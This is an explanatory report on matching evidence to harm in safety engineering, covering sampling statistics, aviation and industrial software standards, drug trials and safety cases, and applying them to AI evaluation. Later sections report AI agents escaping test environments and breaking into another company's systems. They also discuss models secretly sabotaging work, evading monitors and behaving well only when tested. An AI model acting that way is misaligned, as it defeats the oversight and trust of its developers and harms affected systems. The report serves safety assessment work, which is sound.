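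*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects to RAND's larger figures, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism is valid for short records, but it doesn't affect the 275 million miles figure, which comes from the exact formula. The 8.8 billion miles would include about 96 deaths, enough for the normal distribution to be a good approximation.

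Aviation regulators set a much lower limit: they want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take more than three centuries.

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids the impractical amount of testing needed to establish very low failure rates. They considered two methods. The first extrapolates from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults, but it also needs far too much testing to support a claim about such low rates. The second has separate teams write the same program and lets the versions vote. If each version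 failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without the tests the method was supposed to avoid.

The argument concerns testing alone. Airliners do fly with software in critical roles, and their makers support it with reviews, analysis and controls on how people write it, applying more of these where a failure could do more harm. Engineers use their judgement to decide whether these measures achieve a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and no test has measured that rate.

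### Testing an AI model by the same rule

For an AI model, inspectors would test answers rather than copies of the model, because all copies are the same. In each trial, they send the model a request and judge the response. Running 299 trials is cheap, and even 3 million may be affordable if a program judges the responses. A standard could therefore require a developer to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of the model's answers to some class of request are harmful, and this requirement would determine the number of tests.

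A claim that fewer than 1 per cent of answers are harmful is weak for a widely used product. If the claim covered every request, a model that answers 100 million requests a day could meet it and still give close to a million harmful answers daily. More trials are needed if the grading program misses harmful answers. If it detects only 80 per cent of them, supporting the same claim takes 373 trials with no harmful answers detected, instead of 299.

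The most basic difficulty is where the requests come from. Sampling standards require inspectors to pick items from the lot at random, without regard to their quality. Testers of AI models usually write their requests or take them from a published set, so a test with no failures supports a claim only about requests of that kind. Suppose 4 per cent of real requests are in a language that the test set leaves out, and the model gives harmful answers to half of them. The true failure rate is then at least 2 per cent, but more tests from the same set will not reveal it. Developers can instead sample from records of actual use while protecting users' privacy, but a new model has no such records.

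For deliberate misuse, the relevant measure is how much effort it takes to find a wording that defeats a model's safeguards. A failure rate doesn't measure that, even if it comes from a perfect random sample of ordinary requests. If one wording in a thousand works, a person who tries a thousand different wordings has about a 63 per cent chance of finding one.

Some recent work tries to predict extreme behaviour rather than average behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each test request would draw out a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of requests grew, and the paper used this trend to forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times more requests than were tested. This improves on counting failures because it uses information from tests in which nothing went wrong.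 But the forecast assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, so it may not hold against an attacker who looks for requests unlike them.

The rule also requires independent trials. AI models usually add some randomness to their answers, so testers often send each request several times. Thirty requests sent ten times each make 300 runs, but they contain much less information than 300 different requests. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this, which divides the number of runs by

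1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of runs per request and r is the correlation between runs of the same request. With ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent ones. They support a limit of about 5 per cent, and not the 1 per cent that a simple count would suggest. Requests that a tester produces by filling in one template have the same problem. A clean run makes it worse, because if every run succeeded, the results contain no information about how strongly the runs are correlated. The tester has to take that figure from other tests or assume the worst.

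Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT) to assume a normal distribution, are too narrow for small sets of questions. *Automated Driving System Safety* makes the same criticism about crash counts. The problem is clearest when a model gets a perfect score. The usual formula then gives an error bar of zero width whether the model passed 20 tests or 2,000, while the zero-failure rule gives upper limits on the failure rate of 14 per cent and 0.15 per cent respectively.

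*MIL-STD-1916*, the Department of Defense's successor to the cancelled military standard, sets strict rules for when old results stop counting on production lines that inspect continuously. The inspector checks every unit at first, and moves to sampling only after an unbroken run of good ones. If the product's configuration changes, or production stops for more than three working days, the inspector goes back to checking every unit. For an AI model, that would mean starting again with every new version and every change of instructions or tools.

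Switching rules need a long series of lots from one unchanged process, so most of their benefit is lost for AI systems. ISO applies its scheme separately to each production process, and a developer who releases a few models a year, each trained differently, never builds up such a series. The closest match in the older standards is the isolated lot. Under the 1989 standard, the buyer of an isolated lot should ignore the supplier's average and choose a plan by the worst quality it would let through, with a consumer's risk (the chance of accepting a lot that bad) of 5 or 10 per cent. The zero-failure rule is such a plan, so it is a reasonable model for a clause about a single version of an AI system. Because each version is treated as an isolated lot, a developer's good record with earlier versions shouldn't reduce the number of tests.

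Shewhart's chart is easier to apply to AI, because it can follow one version of a model while people use it. Suppose reviewers check a fresh random sample of 1,000 answers every day, and 2 per cent normally break the developer's rules. The three-sigma limits are then about 0.7 and 3.3 per cent. A day at 4 per cent would be a signal to look for a cause, perhaps a changed instruction or a new trick spreading among users. But the chart would do little to detect rare harms. If one answer in 100,000 were dangerous, reviewers would see one about every hundred days.

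## How do safety-critical industries match the evidence to the harm?

Evidence costs money, so many industries demand more of it where a failure would do more harm. An airliner's flight controls, for example, need more evidence of safety than its film player, because a fault in the controls could kill everyone on board. Engineers grade a component by the harm its failure could cause, and this grade, called an *integrity level*, determines how much evidence the maker must produce.

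### From hazard to level in aircraft software

Aircraft engineers grade the harm a failure could cause before anyone writes the software. Under ARP4754B, an industry guideline outlined in LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing*, they carry out a functional hazard analysis, in which they list what each system does, consider what would happen if it failed, and rate the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The rating determines a level from A to E, which they assign to the software and electronics involved.

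Suppose a system that lands an aircraft automatically in fog fails. If it switches off with a warning at a safe height, the crew can climb away and try again, but people may die if it steers off course just above the runway without a warning. The worse outcome sets the level, so the software is level A. The film player is level E if it can't affect anything else.

The software standard DO-178C then turns the level into a list of objectives. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, gives the number at each level:

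| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Some objectives also require independence, meaning that whoever produced an item cannot verify it, according to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*. This applies to about thirty objectives at level A and only a few at level D. Moving from level B to A adds just two objectives but requires a second person for about a dozen more checks.

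The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, not a legal requirement, so a maker can propose another method if it can persuade the agency. A maker that uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's level, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

Matching the evidence to the harm depends on rating the hazard correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing rated its unintended activation in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. In 2018 and 2019, two crews could not regain control and their planes crashed, killing 346 people. More testing of the software against its requirements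 would probably not have helped, because the requirements themselves were unsafe.

### The hardest coverage test

Under DO-178C, testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the program those tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

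Thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, offer a simple example. Suppose they should open only if the aircraft is on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled a lever. There are four combinations:

| Test | On the ground? | Lever pulled? | Correct result | Result if the programmer wrote "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Open | Open |
| 2 | Yes | No | Stay shut | Open |
| 3 | No | Yes | Stay shut | Open |
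| 4 | No | No | Stay shut | Stay shut |

Tests 1 and 4 are enough for level B, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. But they would miss the error if a programmer wrote "or" instead of "and", which would let the reversers open in flight. MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3. Test 1 differs from test 2 only in the lever and from test 3 only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and each difference changes the result. Tests 2 and 3 would both expose the error.

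A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false values, but MC/DC usually needs only 11 tests. However, it can't reveal a condition that everyone forgot. If the thrust reversers should also stay shut above a certain speed and no requirement specifies this, the software will pass.

### Levels with failure rates attached

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, such as the automatic shutdown valves in chemical plants. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one band of permitted failure rates for systems that act only occasionally and another for systems that act often or continuously.

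| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high once every five years, and the plant's owner will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. The shutdown valve may then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which falls in SIL 3. If the pressure rose too high only once in fifty years, SIL 2 would be enough. The level depends on how often the danger arises as well as on the harm, while the hazard rating in aviation starts from the harm alone.

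Rapita Systems also lists failure rates beside the aircraft levels, with one in a billion for level A. Those rates are limits on failures of the aircraft's systems, and DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate for the software. IEC 61508 is similar in practice. Engineers calculate rates for random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks, but for software the standard mostly recommends techniques, more strongly at higher levels. Both standards are based on the assumption that more careful work leaves fewer faults, but neither gives a figure for the reduction.

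### Why most objectives concern how people made the software

Testing cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, so DO-178C relies on evidence about how the software was developed. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* describes the standard's objectives as process requirements and counts 43 of the 71 as verification objectives. Besides running the program, verification includes reviewing the software's requirements against those of the larger system, the design against the requirements, and the code against the design. At the higher levels, reviewers should be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement and find a test for that requirement. Code that traces to no requirement must be explained or removed.

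The standard doesn't fully explain why meeting these objectives makes software safe enough. Explicate '78, a project at NASA's Langley Research Center, reconstructed the argument from what the standard states and implies.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that a learned model breaks the chain from requirement to code, because nobody can directly trace the values that training produces back to the system's purpose. For example, engineers can write a requirement that a model find the runway in a camera picture, but they can't divide it into smaller requirements for each of a million internal values. The training pictures serve as those detailed requirements instead. If they include no snow-covered runways, a requirement is in effect missing, and a reviewer reading the documents could easily overlook it.

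*Coverage* also loses most of its meaning for a network, which typically performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture and makes few decisions of the kind that MC/DC examines. One picture could run every statement and prove almost nothing. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of adequate coverage measures among the limits of testing learned systems. Mathematical proof would give stronger guarantees, but the paper notes that it is hard to apply to large models and to properties that have no formula, and "contains a runway" is presumably one of those.

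DO-178C still works for the ordinary code that runs the neural network. Meeting the standard gives good evidence that the computer does the network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the network can find runways.

### What aviation bodies have done about machine learning

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), set out what a new standard would need. The committee then began writing that standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

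The August 2025 draft still sets objectives that vary with the harm, and adds requirements for data quality. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than level C, so a maker cannot use the standard for a function that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE describe this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. DO-178C requires more evidence when the harm is greater, but the committee instead excluded the functions that could do the most harm, which seems sensible when nobody knows what evidence would be enough.

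The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The first issue leaves out human factors and information security, which separate reports are due to cover. Another report, on models that learn by trial and error, is planned for June 2027.

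EASA has been writing its own guidance and rules, and it sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no real-time human involvement. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds Level 3 and more types of AI, and took comments until August.

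EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposed matching the evidence to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. A software tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces, but it does if people use its output in safety work without that check. Checking can greatly reduce the evidence needed, but only if it is thorough and independent. EASA warns that users can trust a system too much and that simply placing a person in the loop is not enough.

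### How drug approval differs

Drug regulators put much more weight on results. Since 1962, US law has required makers to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The law defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Makers must also show that the drug is safe and that they can manufacture it consistently, but they don't have to explain how it works. In this respect, a learned model is more like a drug than conventional aircraft software.

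The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally expected two controlled trials because the law uses the plural "investigations". In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or a placebo and compare the results. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial. If the trials are independent, its chance of appearing to work in both is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600.

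Requiring a second trial also makes it harder for good drugs to pass. A drug that works and has a 90 per cent chance of success in each trial has only an 81 per cent chance of succeeding in both. Factory sampling involves the same trade-off between producer's and consumer's risk. A second trial in different hospitals can also show that the first result depended on unusual patients or careless staff, but if both trials measure the wrong outcome, the second won't reveal the mistake.

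Congress changed the law in 1997 so that the FDA could accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and the agency has often done so for cancers and rare diseases. In early 2026 its leaders announced that this would become the default. The law still requires "substantial evidence", but less evidence is now usually enough to meet that requirement.

Greater severity raises the standard of evidence in aviation, but it can lower it in medicine. The FDA may accept weaker evidence for a drug against a deadly disease with no other treatment, because patients die while they wait for a second trial. Integrity levels account only for the harm a product might do, not the harm of going without it.

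Drug trials can also miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of harm after it approves a drug.

### Evidence during operation

Some safety systems stand idle for months, and a fault can go unnoticed until someone needs them. Initial approval is weak evidence that such a system still works, so regulators require operators to keep testing it.

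The licence of an American nuclear reactor includes technical specifications, which set out what equipment must work and how often operators must test it. Emergency diesel generators power the cooling systems if the electricity grid fails. A typical specification requires operators to start each generator every 31 days and confirm that it reaches the right voltage and frequency. If one fails, they commonly have 72 hours to repair it. If they can't, they must shut down the reactor within another 6 hours and finish cooling it within 36. If operators discover that they missed a test, they have a limited time to do it before they must treat the generator as failed.

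Engineers can estimate how much frequent testing helps. If hidden faults occur at a low, constant rate λ and operators test every T hours, the average chance that a fault has disabled the equipment when someone needs it is about

λ × T / 2

because a fault goes unnoticed, on average, for half the time between tests. Suppose the shutdown valve in the chemical plant develops one hidden fault per million hours. With yearly tests, its average chance of failing when needed is about 1 in 230. With monthly tests it is about 1 in 2,700, which meets the plant's limit of 1 in 2,000. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and causes none. Diesel generators did not fit the second assumption well, because frequent fast starts from cold wore out the engines. The US nuclear regulator moved to reduce such tests in the 1980s.

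Safety rules can also require evidence before each job. In *lockout-tagout*, a worker who is about to repair a machine shuts it down, cuts off its energy, locks the switch in the off position, attaches a warning tag and releases any stored energy, such as compressed air. US workplace rules then require the worker to verify that the machine is isolated before touching it, often by pressing the start button. This check can reveal that the worker locked the wrong switch.

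The evidence applies only to that job. If energy could build up again, the worker must keep checking until the work is finished. For circuits above 600 volts, the worker must also check the voltage tester immediately before and after using it, because a broken tester gives the same reading as a dead circuit.

### Incident practices for AI training and testing

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The practices followed a summer in which several AI companies said their models had escaped from test environments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ExecutiveGov explains that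 "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use instead of AI.

The document defines a *control incident* as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that an attacker tricks the agent into taking count as instructed. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

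An article in the National Law Review (2026) describes the practices. Before a training run or test, the organisation assesses the risks, and it starts or resumes work only when its leaders are satisfied with them. One assessment can cover several runs. The organisation keeps records that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did. After an incident, it documents the decision to resume and the risk it has accepted. It also notifies anyone whose systems the agent compromised, makes any legally required reports, and voluntarily shares details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA.

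Like a reactor's technical specifications, the practices call for new evidence before work resumes. But a reactor's operators must meet a specified voltage and deadline, which a regulator can enforce. Leaders of an AI company only have to be "satisfied", and they may themselves want the run to go ahead. The practices also recommend working with outside auditors, which would help, but the company still makes the decision.

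The lawyer Frances Green, who wrote the article, expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, even though they are voluntary. NIST also plans to revise its main incident response guidance to cover AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A US Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

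## When should a standard ask for an argument instead of a list of tests?

The aircraft software standard DO-178C lists up to 71 objectives but doesn't fully explain why software that meets them is safe enough. The committee that wrote it did that reasoning, and a maker only has to meet the objectives. A *safety case* instead requires the maker to argue in writing, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This is useful when no committee knows enough to write such a list, but it also lets the maker choose the argument for approving its own system.

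### From reactors to oil platforms

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a University of York paper by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Britain's early nuclear power stations differed considerably, so one detailed set of design rules would have suited few of them. Instead, each operator explained why its reactor was safe, and inspectors decided whether to accept the explanation.

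The offshore oil industry followed after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. On 6 July 1988, the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a plate that was not leak-tight. That night the other pump failed, and the night shift, unaware that the valve was missing, started the pump under maintenance. Fuel escaped and exploded. The platform's fire walls could not withstand a blast, and neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline.

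Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, reported in 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the explosion, but Cullen found such inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety. Detailed regulations covered many items of equipment, but nobody had to show that the platform as a whole could survive a major explosion. Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for each platform, showing that they had identified and controlled the major hazards and that the crew would have a refuge and a way to escape. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

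The rules were only partly to blame for the Piper Alpha disaster. The crews had also been careless with the permits that should have told the night shift about the valve. A safety case can't make anyone fill in a permit properly, but it might have made the company consider what would happen when someone didn't.

### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers often draw these parts as a diagram of linked boxes. A carefully written safety case also includes its assumptions and the evidence against its claim.

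Recent work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, provides material for a small example. In November 2026, the company agreed that an outside testing organisation, Apollo Research, would assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An illustrative safety case based on those claims might look like this:

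| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Employees can use this version of the model for programming without it secretly sabotaging their work |
| Argument | Training gave the model no reason to sabotage work, it has shown no sign of doing so, and monitors would catch an attempt |
| Evidence | A review of how training scored the model, results of hostile tests, records of internal use, and trials in which monitors looked for planted sabotage |
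| Assumptions | The tests resemble real work, and the model can't tell them apart |
| Counter-evidence | Alerts that nobody has explained, and planted sabotage that the monitors missed |

The argument shows that the four claims depend on each other, whereas a list of tests would check each one separately. The claim that models have not attempted subversion is based on nobody having noticed an attempt, which is weak evidence unless the monitors would notice one.

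The same problem arises when someone adds up test results. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model would sabotage work. A test exposes 60 per cent of the models that would, and never accuses a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it would sabotage work falls to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.09, or 9 per cent

A second, equally good test whose misses are unrelated to the first's would reduce the chance to about 4 per cent. If it misses exactly the same models, the chance stays at 9 per cent. A checklist would record two passes either way. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the second pass adds anything, and a reviewer can challenge the explanation.

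### Requiring an argument without writing it

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case but leaves its content largely to the maker. It has long lists of topics for the safety case to address, such as weather, road conditions and pedestrian behaviour, along with common mistakes in reasoning. Some topics are compulsory, but a maker can leave out others if it records an acceptable reason. The standard does not set a number of test miles or a pass mark for a driving test.

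The maker also has to choose measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. For example, if the maker claims that the car nearly always detects cyclists in time to brake, it should count how often the car doesn't. If that happens too often, part of the argument has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. An independent assessor checks whether the safety case meets the standard. But because UL 4600 has no common pass mark, two makers could satisfy it with cars that are not equally safe.

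The University of York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, covers a smaller claim, about one machine-learning component inside a larger system. Its worked example is a component that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car. The method has six stages:

1. Define what the component does, and which of the car's safety requirements depend on it.
2. Turn those into measurable requirements for the component, such as how accurately it must detect people in different conditions.
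3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way the developers trained it.
5. Verify the trained model, using data that the developers did not use to build it.
6. Show that the component still meets its requirements once it is installed in the car.

Each stage of AMLAS comes with a partly written argument for the developer to complete. If the training pictures include few people in wheelchairs, the developer should discover the gap at the third stage, when they have to argue that the data are complete. AMLAS sets the order of the reasoning but does not set the required accuracy, which has to come from the safety requirements for the whole car.

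Both UL 4600 and AMLAS depend on a description of where the system will operate. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. They overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too narrow, and have to address risks they can't control if it is too wide. They then argue that the system is safe under specified conditions, usually considering its intended use rather than deliberate attacks. Long argues that it is unclear how to apply these methods to highly capable AI systems. A self-driving car can be restricted to certain streets and dry weather, but a general-purpose model that writes and runs its own programs has no comparable limits, and deliberate misuse is one of the main concerns.

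### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to the most capable AI models. It proposed four kinds of argument that a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent it from causing one, it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm, or AI advisers that have earned trust judge it safe.

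The inability argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. In 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, wrote a template for applying it to cyberattack risks. The developer identifies ways a model could help an attacker, chooses tasks that stand in for them, and shows that the model fails those tasks. In 2026, OpenAI said its Astra models might have a "critical level of cyber capability". A developer would need a different argument for a model with that capability. The institute's researchers have also sketched a safety case that relies on control.

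These early documents were outlines. Anthropic, another AI company, described its own as sketches of an argument's structure and said that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, the full case would end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but there is no generally accepted way to calculate one.

Feakins and colleagues think that this work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They mainly object that it concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. In aerospace, they argue, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one step in showing that. They conclude that a safety case for a frontier model should start before training and cover choices such as which data to leave out. They also object to details, such as a template in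 which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them.

The criticism is mostly convincing, although it comes from the field whose methods it recommends, and Habli also co-wrote AMLAS. Records from training can reveal problems that a final test would miss. Aircraft engineers know which design decisions make an engine safer because they understand how engines fail, but AI developers know much less about which training decisions produce a trustworthy model. A safety case that covers a model's whole life would have more evidence, but many of its arguments would still be weak.

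Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates, partly because different teams can use a term such as "robustness" for different claims. They also note that many AI systems have no stable set of correct answers to test against. Their case study is an AI tool that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Developers of such systems often argue that the AI is no worse than the existing process, but Lee and colleagues note that nobody may ever have certified that process. If nobody has, matching it doesn't show that the AI is safe. A supplier may also update the underlying model without telling the organisation that wrote the safety case.

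One way to handle frequent updates is to automate the safety case. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype that attaches machine-readable safety statements to each piece of data and software, and blocks a release if they don't meet a fixed policy. In one example, a question-answering system counts as truthful if it draws on certified data and finds the right documents more than 90 per cent of the time. The program can quickly recheck both conditions after every update. But a system can find the right document and still misreport it, and the program reruns the tests without checking the argument that the two conditions are enough to show truthfulness.

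### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most early work dealt with releasing models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026, attention turned to training as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a company continues any frontier *reinforcement learning* run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI said that this documentation should ideally amount to a full safety case, but called that an "aspirational north star".

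*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. Under the guidelines, developers explain how training will discourage bad behaviour and how they will contain and monitor the model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the approval procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

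The guidelines specify when approval lapses. The company should have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument. Training should also pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. But the guidelines set no common criterion for accepting the argument as a whole. Everyone with a veto works for the company, and these employees decide how much risk is acceptable. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument, which gives outsiders some influence but no veto.

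*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) calls the guidelines a good list to aspire to and far better than existing practice, but doubts that completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. One worry is that a list of remaining risks leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was still working towards full safety cases. If a company can decide for itself what counts as a safety case, outsiders can infer little from the term about the quality of the argument.

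### Paper safety cases

A Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

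Feakins and colleagues call this kind of bureaucratic exercise "paper safety". It can happen with a list of tests too, since people can tick boxes without looking. But a long written argument can give the impression that somebody has thought carefully about the danger.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the form itself encourages mistakes. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. On the Nimrod, an engineer with that task might have started from the hot pipe and asked how fuel could reach it.

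Alan Wassyng and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada raised a different objection in the same year, that engineers had no agreed criteria for deciding when an argument is good enough. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same safety case. This is a serious problem for a standard, because firms need to know what will pass and regulators need to treat firms alike.

With frontier models, people can also disagree about whether anyone could write a good argument at all. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Westover thinks reviewers would probably approve dangerous models based on loose judgements, because companies would face strong pressure to continue. Westover's lesser worry is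 that regulators or auditors without a principled way to judge the arguments could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

Westover criticises schemes that wait for a dangerous release before stopping anything, comparing them to braking only at the edge of a cliff. This criticism applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, which take effect earlier, during training. The objection that nobody can write a compelling argument applies both during training and at release. In principle, a weak argument should lead to a refusal, and the developer would have to wait. Westover argues that the people in charge are unlikely to keep refusing.

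### Making reviewers look for faults

The simplest way to counter confirmation bias is to assign someone to disagree, as OpenAI's guidelines do. This works best if the challenger has full access to the evidence and nothing to gain from approval. A colleague from another team is a better challenger than the original author, but still has a stake in the company's success. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI goes further, since OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its public reports but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

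Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with *risk cases*, to focus attention on the dangers. Clymer and colleagues recommended having both, so that reviewers would hear the arguments for and against a model. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. That may be a good reason not to rename the document, but it doesn't weaken the reasons for having a separate argument against the model.

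*Assurance 2.0*, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes doubts part of the safety case. Reviewers record every reason to think that a claim may be false or an inference may not hold. The developer must answer each doubt, change the system, or explain why the remaining risk is small enough to accept. In the sabotage example, a reviewer might write that the model could recognise tests and behave well only during them. The developer could respond by running tests disguised as ordinary work, but the doubt would stay on record if the disguise was poor.

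The method also involves judging how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One way to measure this is to divide the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In the sabotage example, a harmless model always passes the test and a dangerous one passes 40 per cent of the time, so a pass has a ratio of 1 / 0.4, or 2.5. If the test exposed 95 per cent of dangerous models instead, the ratio would be 20. If dangerous models passed as often as harmless ones, the ratio would be 1, and a pass would be no evidence that a model is harmless.

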